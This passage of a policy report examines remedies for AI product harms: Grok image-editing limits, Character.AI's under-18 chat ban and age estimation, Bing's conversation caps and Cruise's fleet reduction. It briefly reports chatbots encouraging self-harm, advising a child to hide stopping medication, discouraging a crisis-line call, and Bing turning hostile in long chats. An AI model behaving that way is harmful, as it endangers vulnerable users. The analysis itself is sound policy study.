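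A national block stops people inside the country from making pictures, but people elsewhere can still make pictures of them. Somebody in London, for example, could alter a photo of a woman in Jakarta. X's own country limits have the same weakness if they depend on where the user is, as such limits usually do.

Country limits also depend on local law, which may not cover a harm until after it has occurred. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence in January, but creating one became an offence only on 6 February, after both rounds of Reuters' tests. Because X did not say which countries its block covered, outsiders could not tell whether a picture made in Britain was a failure of the block or something X had chosen to allow.

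### Investigations in Britain and Brussels

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the limits of the Online Safety Act. The Act covers what users share with one another, search results and pornography, but generally not a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet.

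British online safety law therefore had much the same gap as X's restrictions. Data protection law reaches further. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It is examining, among other things, whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case was still open after nine months, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that unverified accounts could, under certain conditions, view some of the pornography behind X's age checks, and X fixed this when told. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

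Ofcom can also ask a court to block a site, but that is slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggested giving Ofcom a new power to require a service to take interim action in urgent cases. With that power, Ofcom could have ordered X in the first week of January to switch off the editing of people's photos. Instead, X chose its own remedy and began with the paywall.

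The European Commission opened its case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act covers X but did not cover Grok's own website and apps.

The Commission had still not announced a decision in early December. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely tied to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a risky feature out of their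 reports by treating it as a separate product.

### The EU ban on nudification

An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

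General image tools can stay on the market under the EU ban on AI nudification apps if they have proper safeguards. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if its system exists to make the banned images, or if the system's design makes them foreseeable and reproducible and lacks reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

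For a product like Grok, the ban therefore in effect requires feature gating. A paywall alone probably wouldn't satisfy it, because subscribers could still make the pictures. The same amendment also helps with the problem of entry points, because it puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of systems whose provider also made the underlying model and of systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok's app and website appear to fit the first description and its account on X the second, so one regulator could examine them all.

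But the ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry. A picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't show her intimate parts and may not show sexual activity. AI Forensics warned in January that laws limited to explicit images miss this kind of abuse. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines could clarify which images the ban covers.

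The ban will be harder to enforce against sites whose only purpose is to make fake nude images of people. Nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though a single day is too short a test of enforcement.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The association was often loose. Manipulated images of eight members were online, pages for 22 members linked to a tool for making such images, and others appeared only in leftover search results.

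Strict limits on Grok could send some of its users to these sites, but the limits would still reduce the harm if fewer people made the effort. Grok's convenience seems to have mattered a great deal. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, while Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. To reach the smaller sites, Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for the app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars that those sites rely on.

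## Character.AI's ban on chats for under-18s

An age limit is harder to apply than X's limit on who could edit pictures with Grok, because X could check its own subscription records, whereas a company rarely knows for certain how old its users are. Character.AI, the companion app, faced this problem in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots but still allowed adults to. The ban completely removed the feature most closely tied to the harm for children the company identified as under 18, but it is much less clear how many children it identified.

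### From the first lawsuit to the ban

People on Character.AI chat with "characters", which other users have set up to play anyone from a celebrity to a therapist. The minimum age was 13, or 16 in Europe.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with its characters. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Futurism's reporters soon afterwards found many characters on the app devoted to suicide, and that one character discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis hotline.

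On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI changed its product to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Engineers seldom build such changes in a day, so the company probably knew about the problem earlier. Counting the company's delay from the lawsuit therefore gives only a minimum.

That December, two Texas families sued Character.AI over harm to children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had encouraged one child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The company built a separate model for teenagers, with tighter rules against romantic and suggestive replies, and added parental controls (TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*).

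These early measures were mostly feature gating. They kept children on the app and tried to make the chatbots' replies safer, but testers continued to find failures. In September 2025, the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published tests in which researchers used accounts registered to children. The researchers logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health, including a chatbot that told a user to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from parents. The tests show what children could encounter on the app, but they don't measure how often real children did.

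Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025. It cited questions from regulators about the content teenagers might see and about how open-ended chat in general might affect them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The second concern explains why the company went beyond filters, since making each reply safer will not remove the risk if it comes from hours of intimate conversation.

Character.AI announced the ban just over a year after the first lawsuit, and the ban took effect on 25 November, 13 months after the lawsuit. Waymo took 38 days to approve its school bus update, and Google removed its liver-test answers nine days after a newspaper reported them. Character.AI was giving up more than either company, since the ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users. But it could have imposed the two-hour limit that preceded the ban at any time during that year, and would have given up little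 by doing so.

### A daily limit that shrank to nothing

Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, starting on the day of the announcement, and said it would lower the limit in steps until chat ended altogether. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also promised new activities for teenagers, such as making videos, stories and streams with characters.

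The first step, a two-hour limit, probably affected only heavy users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites a company disclosure that users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the site and that more than half belonged to Generation Z or Generation Alpha. If teenagers were close to that average, most would not have noticed the limit.

Character.AI had a good reason to introduce the ban slowly. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban but warned about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. Researchers who study how people leave such products recommend notice, support during the change, and a way to keep old conversations. Character.AI gave 27 days' notice and let minors continue to read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character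 AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The notice period exposed minors for four more weeks to a feature that the company had decided was unsuitable for children. That delay seems justified for a teenager who talks to a character every night, though the company could have closed chat to new under-18 accounts at once.

After the cut-off, minors could still generate images and use the other non-chat features. Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* reports that youth accounts could open descriptions of disturbing role-play scenes and make pictures from them. The article relies on screenshots and doesn't show how common this was. If the article is accurate, the ban reduced the risk of dependence more than the risk of seeing unsuitable content.

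### How the company estimates age

Character.AI had relied mainly on the date of birth users entered. For the ban, it added what it called an age assurance model, which estimates whether a user is under 18. The model bases its estimate on the kinds of characters a person chooses to chat with and on other data from the site and outside companies, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. It checks new and existing users, and anyone it classes as a minor goes automatically to the teenage version.

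An adult whom the model wrongly classifies as under 18 can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company, with a selfie and, if necessary, a government ID. PiunikaWeb reports that Persona deletes the ID after a week and that Character.AI never sees it. Most people never reach this stage, so they don't have to hand over documents, but this makes the accuracy of the first estimate very important.

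PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that, as the deadline approached, adults complained that the app had warned them they would lose chat but gave them no way to appeal by verifying their age. The company was introducing the verification option gradually, so some people got the warning first. These individual complaints don't show how many adults the model misjudged.

The simplest way for a teenager to get round the system is to open a new account with a false date of birth and choose characters that adults like. A new account gives the model little behaviour to analyse, so even a teenager who is eventually detected may be able to chat for some days first. Teenagers could also borrow a parent's account or ask an older sibling to pose for the selfie.

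### What a small error rate does

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports error rates for a similar task, using an AI model to judge whether Reddit posts were probably written by teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model missed 26% of those that belonged in the teenage group. Judging by the paper's other figures, it wrongly included about 1.6% of the rest. Character.AI has different data and may do better or worse, but these rates give a sense of what is realistic.

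Suppose an app has 20 million users, 3 million of them under 18. Two million of the children have given their true age, so the app can bar them without guessing. The model has to find the other million among the 18 million users who say they are adults. It can be set to be lenient or strict. The table gives invented error rates for three settings, and the rates for the middle setting are close to those of the Reddit classifier.

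| Setting | Adults wrongly flagged | Hidden minors missed | Adults barred | Minors missed | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 40% | 170,000 | 400,000 | 22% |
| Middle | 2% | 25% | 340,000 | 250,000 | 31% |
| Strict | 5% | 10% | 850,000 | 100,000 | 49% |

In the middle setting, the model classifies 98% of adults correctly but still bars 340,000 of them. Nearly a third of the people it flags are adults, because there are 17 adults for every hidden minor. A stricter setting catches more minors, but almost half of the people it flags are adults.

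Appeals correct some of these mistakes and add others. If 70% of the 340,000 adults verify their age, 102,000 remain barred, perhaps because they don't want to send a selfie to a company they have never heard of. If 5% of the 750,000 minors the model caught win an appeal by using somebody else's face, 37,500 return. About 290,000 of the 3 million children would then still be chatting.

This would still be a large reduction, but most of it comes from the two million children who gave their true age. The ban makes children less likely to do so, because a 15-year-old who enters the right birthday now gets no chatbot at all, rather than a more restricted one as before. If only one million of the three million had been honest, the middle setting would miss 500,000 children before any appeals.

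The share of Character.AI users who were minors before the ban is uncertain. Company records that Kentucky cited in a lawsuit show 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. That is about 10%, the same share that the company expected the ban to affect. But when Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official forum on Discord, a chat service, half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17. The two figures measure different groups, and forum members are unusually keen. Both could be accurate if teenagers use the app much more than adults do, in which case minors would also account for well over 10% of conversations.

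### Enforcement and use since the ban

The company did not complete the ban on 25 November. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn statement to a bankruptcy court in which the chief executive said the company had spent several months from October 2025 restricting minors' access before eliminating it. In Australia, the company introduced age assurance only in early 2026, after the online safety regulator, eSafety, formally demanded information from it. Until then, the ban there probably relied on the ages users declared.

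Garcia called the company's age verification plan "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). In a court notice of 14 October 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general wrote that the ban applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that people can circumvent it, and that it does not cover the Stories feature.

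These objections identify real gaps but don't show how many children use them. A better test would repeat the ParentsTogether Action exercise with accounts that claim to belong to adults but behave like those of 14-year-olds. Researchers could then record how many the model caught and how long it took. The original tests would be a baseline for the harms children encountered before the ban.

Usage figures add little. The chief executive's statement gives about 12 million monthly users, who average around 120 minutes a day on the app. Earlier reports gave 20 million users and about the same daily average. Losing every minor the company expected to bar would have cut the total by only about two million, so something else must explain most of the difference. Rijo points out that the statement doesn't say whether the new figures date from before or after the company barred minors.

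The ban alone doesn't seem to have ruined the business. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of computing costs, and lawsuits and regulators had deterred investors. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

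The bankruptcy also showed that a voluntary remedy is weak because the next owner can drop it. Among the nine conditions in the notice, the states want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to use age checks that don't rely only on a declared birthday, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. If nobody makes an acceptable offer to keep the app running, the company will close it (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026), which would replace the ban with a withdrawal for all users.

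Barring children from chats does not delete what they have already typed. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports that in late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the company from selling users' chat histories. The states had earlier warned that the company had probably recorded many children's data as adults' data. A buyer that promised to delete only minors' chats would therefore keep the chats of children whom the age check had failed to identify.

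### Where teenagers could go instead

Teenagers who lost access to Character.AI's chats had plenty of alternatives. eSafety examined four companion services (Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi) and found that none had robust age verification. After eSafety sent the companies notices in October 2025, Chub AI blocked access from Australia, Chai began requiring a paid subscription to chat, and Nomi promised better age checks.

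Some users can get past each response. An Australian can reach a blocked site through a VPN (virtual private network), which routes the connection through another country so that the user appears to be there. A VPN would not get around a ban that applied in the same way everywhere. A subscription keeps out only children who have no bank card or gift voucher.

Teenagers who lose access to Character.AI's chats may also turn to general chatbots. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI for company and support. Of the posts on teenage forums that named a product, 62% mentioned Character.AI and 28% mentioned ChatGPT. Smaller companion apps such as Janitor AI and PolyBuzz each appeared in under 3%.

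These percentages combine posts from January 2023 to July 2026, so they don't show whether anyone moved to another app after the ban. Comparing dated posts from before and after November 2025 would give a rough idea. A fall in mentions of Character.AI alongside a rise in mentions of its rivals would suggest displacement, while a fall alone might mean that some teenagers had stopped using these apps. If teenagers did move, the harm would depend on whether the new app was safer than Character.AI.

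### What teenagers say about losing a chatbot

Berkane and colleagues studied posts from teenage forums and found that 27% described emotional support or companionship as a benefit of these chatbots. One teenager credited regular chats with greatly improving their depression. The risk teenagers raised most often was attachment and dependence, which appeared in 19% of posts. One teenager described a session of about 40 hours without sleep or food.

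A chatbot can both comfort a teenager and make them dependent on it, and the most dependent teenagers may suffer most when they lose access. During an outage, one user asked how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of suicide. An outage is unannounced and temporary, so users may react differently to a ban with four weeks' notice. Still, the user's question shows why a company should direct young users to human help before it cuts them off, as well as afterward.

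Namvarpour and colleagues found similar accounts in 3,930 Reddit posts that they judged relevant to teenagers. People described comfort, but also dependence and damage to their schoolwork and friendships. They were distressed when a platform changed or its service was interrupted, and knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. Adults have reacted similarly when companies changed or retired a chatbot they were attached to.

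Blake and colleagues identify three reasons young people use Character.AI: managing emotions, experimenting creatively and exploring identity. Most of the Discord users they studied had made their own characters. The videos and stories the company offered in place of chat might satisfy some of the creative users, but they would do little for a teenager who used a character to calm down after an argument.

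These studies are mostly qualitative, and none measures how much harm the ban prevented. People who post about chatbots are not typical users, and the researchers inferred ages or took them from what users wrote. The studies do show that the ban had drawbacks for some teenagers. Measuring the benefit would require following young users over time and comparing those who lost access with similar users who kept it, on outcomes such as sleep, self-harm and time with friends. Such a study could distinguish barred users who slept better but had a worse mood for a month from those who moved to another app within a day.

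### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI also estimates its users' ages, but it uses the result to change the chatbot rather than bar minors from it. On 19 August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, and it automatically moves registered users there if its system detects that they are under 18. Koh (2026) reports in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that the teenage version is meant to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders.

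An adult placed there by mistake can ask to verify their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says this check also goes through Persona and uses a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Some countries require everyone to verify their age, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* gives Italy as an example.

OpenAI can set its age detection more strictly than Character.AI can, because an adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses some answers and not the whole chatbot. In the invented example, giving 850,000 adults a slightly more cautious assistant would be a nuisance, but denying them all access would be a serious commercial problem. Teenagers also have less to gain by lying about their age if the version they get is still useful.

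The ban's drawback is that a teenager can still confide in ChatGPT for hours. Berkane and colleagues argue that neither content filters nor age gates can catch emotional reliance, because a teenager's venting about a friend looks like any other conversation. A complete ban on chat ends that reliance on the app that imposes it, for the children it identifies. A teenage version with ordinary content filters would let the reliance continue, so that version would need limits on the relationship itself, as New York's new law requires.

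*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues against both age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms, which would let children keep access to useful tools. Evidence that some teenagers find support in chatbots strengthens this case.

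Parental controls depend on what parents notice. In the Reddit study, parents raised sexual content as a risk about seven times as often as teenagers did, and mentioned emotional support as a benefit in only 5% of posts. The exact figures are uncertain because only 139 of the posts came from parents. A parent looking for explicit messages may overlook a child who has stopped talking to anyone else. Character.AI had offered parental controls before the ban, but they did not settle the concerns that led to it.

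### National age limits in Australia and Britain

A national rule can cover many companies at once, which makes it harder for a child to switch from one app to another. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms in Australia have had to stop children under 16 from creating or keeping an account, according to *Character.AI*, eSafety's advice to families. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornography.

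Other platforms face the same trade-off as Character.AI between wrongly flagging adults and missing children. Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox have all stepped up efforts to identify children's accounts, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). They have an advantage over a companion app because years of posts and a list of school friends reveal more about a person's age than their choice of fictional characters. Account history also helps platforms detect VPN use. If an account has been used in Brisbane for three years and appears to move to Norway on the day an age rule takes effect, the platform has good reason to suspect a VPN.

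The number of accounts that platforms close under such a rule resembles a recall's completion rate. Suppose a million children under 16 have accounts, and the platforms close 800,000 of them. If 300,000 of those children open new accounts with a false age or through a VPN, 500,000 children still have accounts. The platforms can truthfully report that they closed 80% of the accounts, while the number of children with accounts has fallen by 50%.

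VPN downloads are a poor measure of how many children evade the rule. Adults also use VPNs to avoid showing a document to a pornography site, and a child who borrows an adult's account doesn't need one. A survey that asked children directly and kept their answers from parents and platforms would give a better estimate, especially if it had also asked them before the rule began.

Regulators can also look for failures themselves, as Ofcom did when it found the gap in X's age checks, which children could get through without a VPN or a false birthday. eSafety learned how weak the companion apps' checks were because it could compel the companies to answer its questions. The threat of publication seems to have prompted several of the improvements that followed.

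## Limits on volume: Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Cruise's robotaxis

Character.AI's two-hour daily limit for children was only a step toward a ban, but in 2023 limits on use were the main remedy for two other AI products. Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five exchanges after it became hostile in long ones, and California had Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision. Limiting use suited Bing much better because the chatbot's fault grew worse as a conversation went on, whereas a single Cruise car could seriously injure someone on a single trip.

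### Why long conversations turned hostile

Microsoft set no limit on how long people could chat when it launched a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* quotes a user who suggested on 13 February that open-ended chat in a search engine "might prove to be a bad idea". Three days later, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation with the chatbot that had unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire.

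The evening before Roose's column, Microsoft had published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It traces the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions and gives two causes: the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone.

Both causes fit the way the chatbot worked. Bing sent the model each user message along with the recent conversation, some search results and Microsoft's standing instructions, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). In a new chat, little besides the instructions shaped the model's replies, but after 20 exchanges the conversation probably influenced them more than the instructions did, because language models tend to continue a text in the style of what came before. If a user had been goading the chatbot and it had already answered sharply once or twice, another sharp reply was a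 natural continuation. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* adds that the model sometimes could not distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions.

### From five turns to thirty

Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns per session and 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February, ten days after the launch and four days after the post that Engadget quotes. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the model no longer received the old conversation.

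The session limit accounted for most of the improvement. People could still spend their 50 daily turns on ten separate conversations, but each was too short for the model's replies to go off course. The daily limit mainly restricted users who kept starting new conversations. Neither limit would stop someone from pasting an old conversation into a new session, or from getting a rude reply to a rude first message.

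When Microsoft announced the limits, it said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If that count includes Bing's replies, 50 messages make 25 turns. Problems could begin at 15 turns, so probably more than 1% of conversations were long enough to have them. The five-turn limit also prevented conversations of six to 14 turns, a length at which Microsoft had not reported problems.

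Users soon asked for longer chats. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced the first increase and attributed the original trouble to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically have found. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reports the rise to 100 turns a day. The later steps in the table come mainly from Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, its report *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*.

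| When | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| March | 10 | 120 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| Later in 2023, initially as a test | 20 | 200 |
| Later in 2023 | 30 | 300 |

### Did the limit fix the chatbot?

The limit kept users from encountering the fault while Microsoft worked on the chatbot. In early March, Microsoft let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. It also said it had corrected behaviour that made some replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

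The later limits are better evidence of a repair than these announcements. In March, Microsoft allowed conversations of 15 turns, the length at which it had first seen trouble, and it later allowed 30. If the fault had still been as bad as in February, it should have reappeared in these longer conversations.

However, Microsoft didn't publish how often the chatbot turned hostile at each conversation length. It could have measured this easily because it raised the limit in steps. When it moved from six turns to ten, for example, it could have compared replies in turns seven to ten with those in the first six. In a February 2024 document, Microsoft (2024) still named the turn limit as its answer to "conversational drift" and said it was still evaluating other approaches. The limit clearly gave Microsoft time to work on the problem, but outsiders can't tell how fully the company had fixed it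 when it relaxed the limit.

By then Microsoft had dropped the daily limit for users of the free chatbot, now called Copilot (MSPoweruser, *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*, 2024). In April 2024, Microsoft removed both limits for business customers with a paid licence. A comparison in Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* from around mid-2024 lists 30 turns per conversation for business users without the licence and unlimited turns for those with it.

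The limit began as a safety measure but had become a reason to pay. This would be hard to defend if long conversations were still dangerous, since paying doesn't keep the model from getting confused. By then, Microsoft may have kept the limit mainly to save computing costs, which rise as a conversation gets longer because the model has to process more text for each reply.

In February 2025, Microsoft was advertising "extended conversation" by voice as a free feature. In a note on Copilot's safeguards dated 10 November, Microsoft (2026) mentions no turn limit but says that Copilot may remind users to take a break after a long continuous conversation. The reminder is closer to a warning label than to throttling, and it addresses the user's habits rather than the model's confusion.

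### Half the cars

Cruise won permission to run a paid robotaxi service around the clock in San Francisco in August 2023. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions. At about 10 p.m. one Thursday, a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and was hit by an emergency vehicle responding to a call, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*.

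The next day, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its active fleet immediately. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The reduction was to last until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took "appropriate corrective actions", according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*.

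The DMV had to ask for the reduction because its rules at the time allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the reduction as voluntary. That made the reduction quick, since a company facing suspension has good reason to accept a milder measure, but it also meant that the arrangement depended on trust.

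### The arithmetic of exposure

For crashes that a single car can cause, the expected number is the miles driven multiplied by the crash rate per mile. Removing half the cars reduces the miles without changing the rate, and it may reduce the miles by less than half because the company can use the remaining cars more. Halving the fleet therefore halves the expected number of such crashes at best, unless the company also makes the cars safer or keeps them off the riskiest roads.

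Cruise later estimated, in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), that one fault in how its cars responded to a collision would create a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose that the full fleet drives 12 million miles a year, an invented figure, and that such collisions happen independently.

| | Expected collisions a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
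| Full fleet, one per 100 million miles | 0.12 | 11% |
| Half fleet, one per 100 million miles | 0.06 | 6% |
| Full fleet, one per 10 million miles | 1.2 | 70% |
| Half fleet, one per 10 million miles | 0.6 | 45% |

Halving the fleet roughly halves the chance that anyone is hurt in a year if the fault is rare, but if the fault is common, the smaller fleet still has nearly a 50% chance of seriously injuring someone. The regulator has to know the fault rate to tell which case applies, and Cruise produced its estimate only in late October, after someone had been hurt.

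### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, about six weeks after the reduction, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour, according to the suspension order from California DMV (2023). She was seriously injured.

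The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its software often responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. According to Cruise, the car had also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. All 950 copies of the driverless software had the same fault in detecting collisions, so any car left on the road could have done the same. Both this crash and the August collision happened at night, when the agreement allowed three times as many cars as during the day.

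The DMV had asked for the reduction because of blocked streets and a collision with an emergency vehicle, so the crash does not prove that the reduction failed. Nobody has published incident rates that would show whether those problems became rarer. But the reduction could not correct a fault that neither the DMV nor, apparently, Cruise knew about.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise met with the DMV the day after the crash. According to the DMV's order, the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service but let the company keep testing with safety drivers.

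Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, knew about the dragging before the meetings. The employees giving the briefings played, or tried to play, the full video, but connection problems probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody pointed out the dragging, because Cruise had decided to let the video "speak for itself". The firm did not find evidence that established an intent to deceive.

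Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The finding on intent therefore calls for caution. The finding that so many employees knew is more credible because it damages the firm's own client.

The omission mattered more than the number of cars because a regulator can only choose a sensible fleet limit if it knows how the cars fail. An official who believes that a car unavoidably hit a pedestrian and then stopped may reasonably leave 150 cars on the road at night. If the official then learns that the car drove on with her underneath, they may want none there until the company finds the cause. A regulator that discovers such an omission will also wonder what else it hasn't been told.

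California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, one of which is that the manufacturer misrepresented safety information. Another covers acts or omissions that make testing unreasonably risky, and the order applies it to Cruise's silence at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". Full disclosure might not have saved the permits, though, because the DMV also treated the car's behaviour as a reason for immediate suspension. If Cruise had disclosed everything, it might have lost its permits sooner but regained them more easily.

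Cruise paused all its driverless cars on 26 October. The fault was relatively easy to repair, and by early November Cruise had a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision. But NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024. GM still uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver assistance system.

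### California's new powers

Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to impose the kind of limit it once had to request. It can limit fleet size, speed and operating hours, restrict where and in what weather cars drive, or require a person in the car, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To have a restriction lifted, the company can submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

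The new reporting duties may be as useful as the new limits. Companies must report the miles their cars drive and every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver, on site or remote, to move it. The DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. With both figures, it can calculate how often cars get stuck per mile and tell whether a restricted fleet has fewer incidents because it is safer or only because it is smaller. The DMV can also act against a company that fails to answer a request for information, although this wouldn't help if officials don't know what to ask.

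### When less use means much less harm

A fleet limit works better against blocked streets than against injuries. One stalled car holds up a lane, but several at the same junction can close the junction. If it takes two stalled cars to cause a jam, halving the fleet cuts the number of possible pairs to about a quarter. The risk of a jam is greatest when one cause stops many cars at once, as in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the road.

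Throttling can do even more against harms that spread from person to person. WhatsApp, the messaging app, limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, and applies a tighter limit to messages already forwarded many times. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. It therefore cannot check each message and block the false ones, but it can limit forwarding without reading them.

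Suppose that everyone who receives a false rumour passes it on to three new people on average. Starting from one person, the tenth round of forwarding reaches about 59,000 people. If a limit halves the average to 1.5, the tenth round reaches only about 58 people, and the rumour takes until the 27th round to reach about 57,000. The slower spread gives fact-checkers or the police more time to respond, but the rumour dies out only if the average falls below one.

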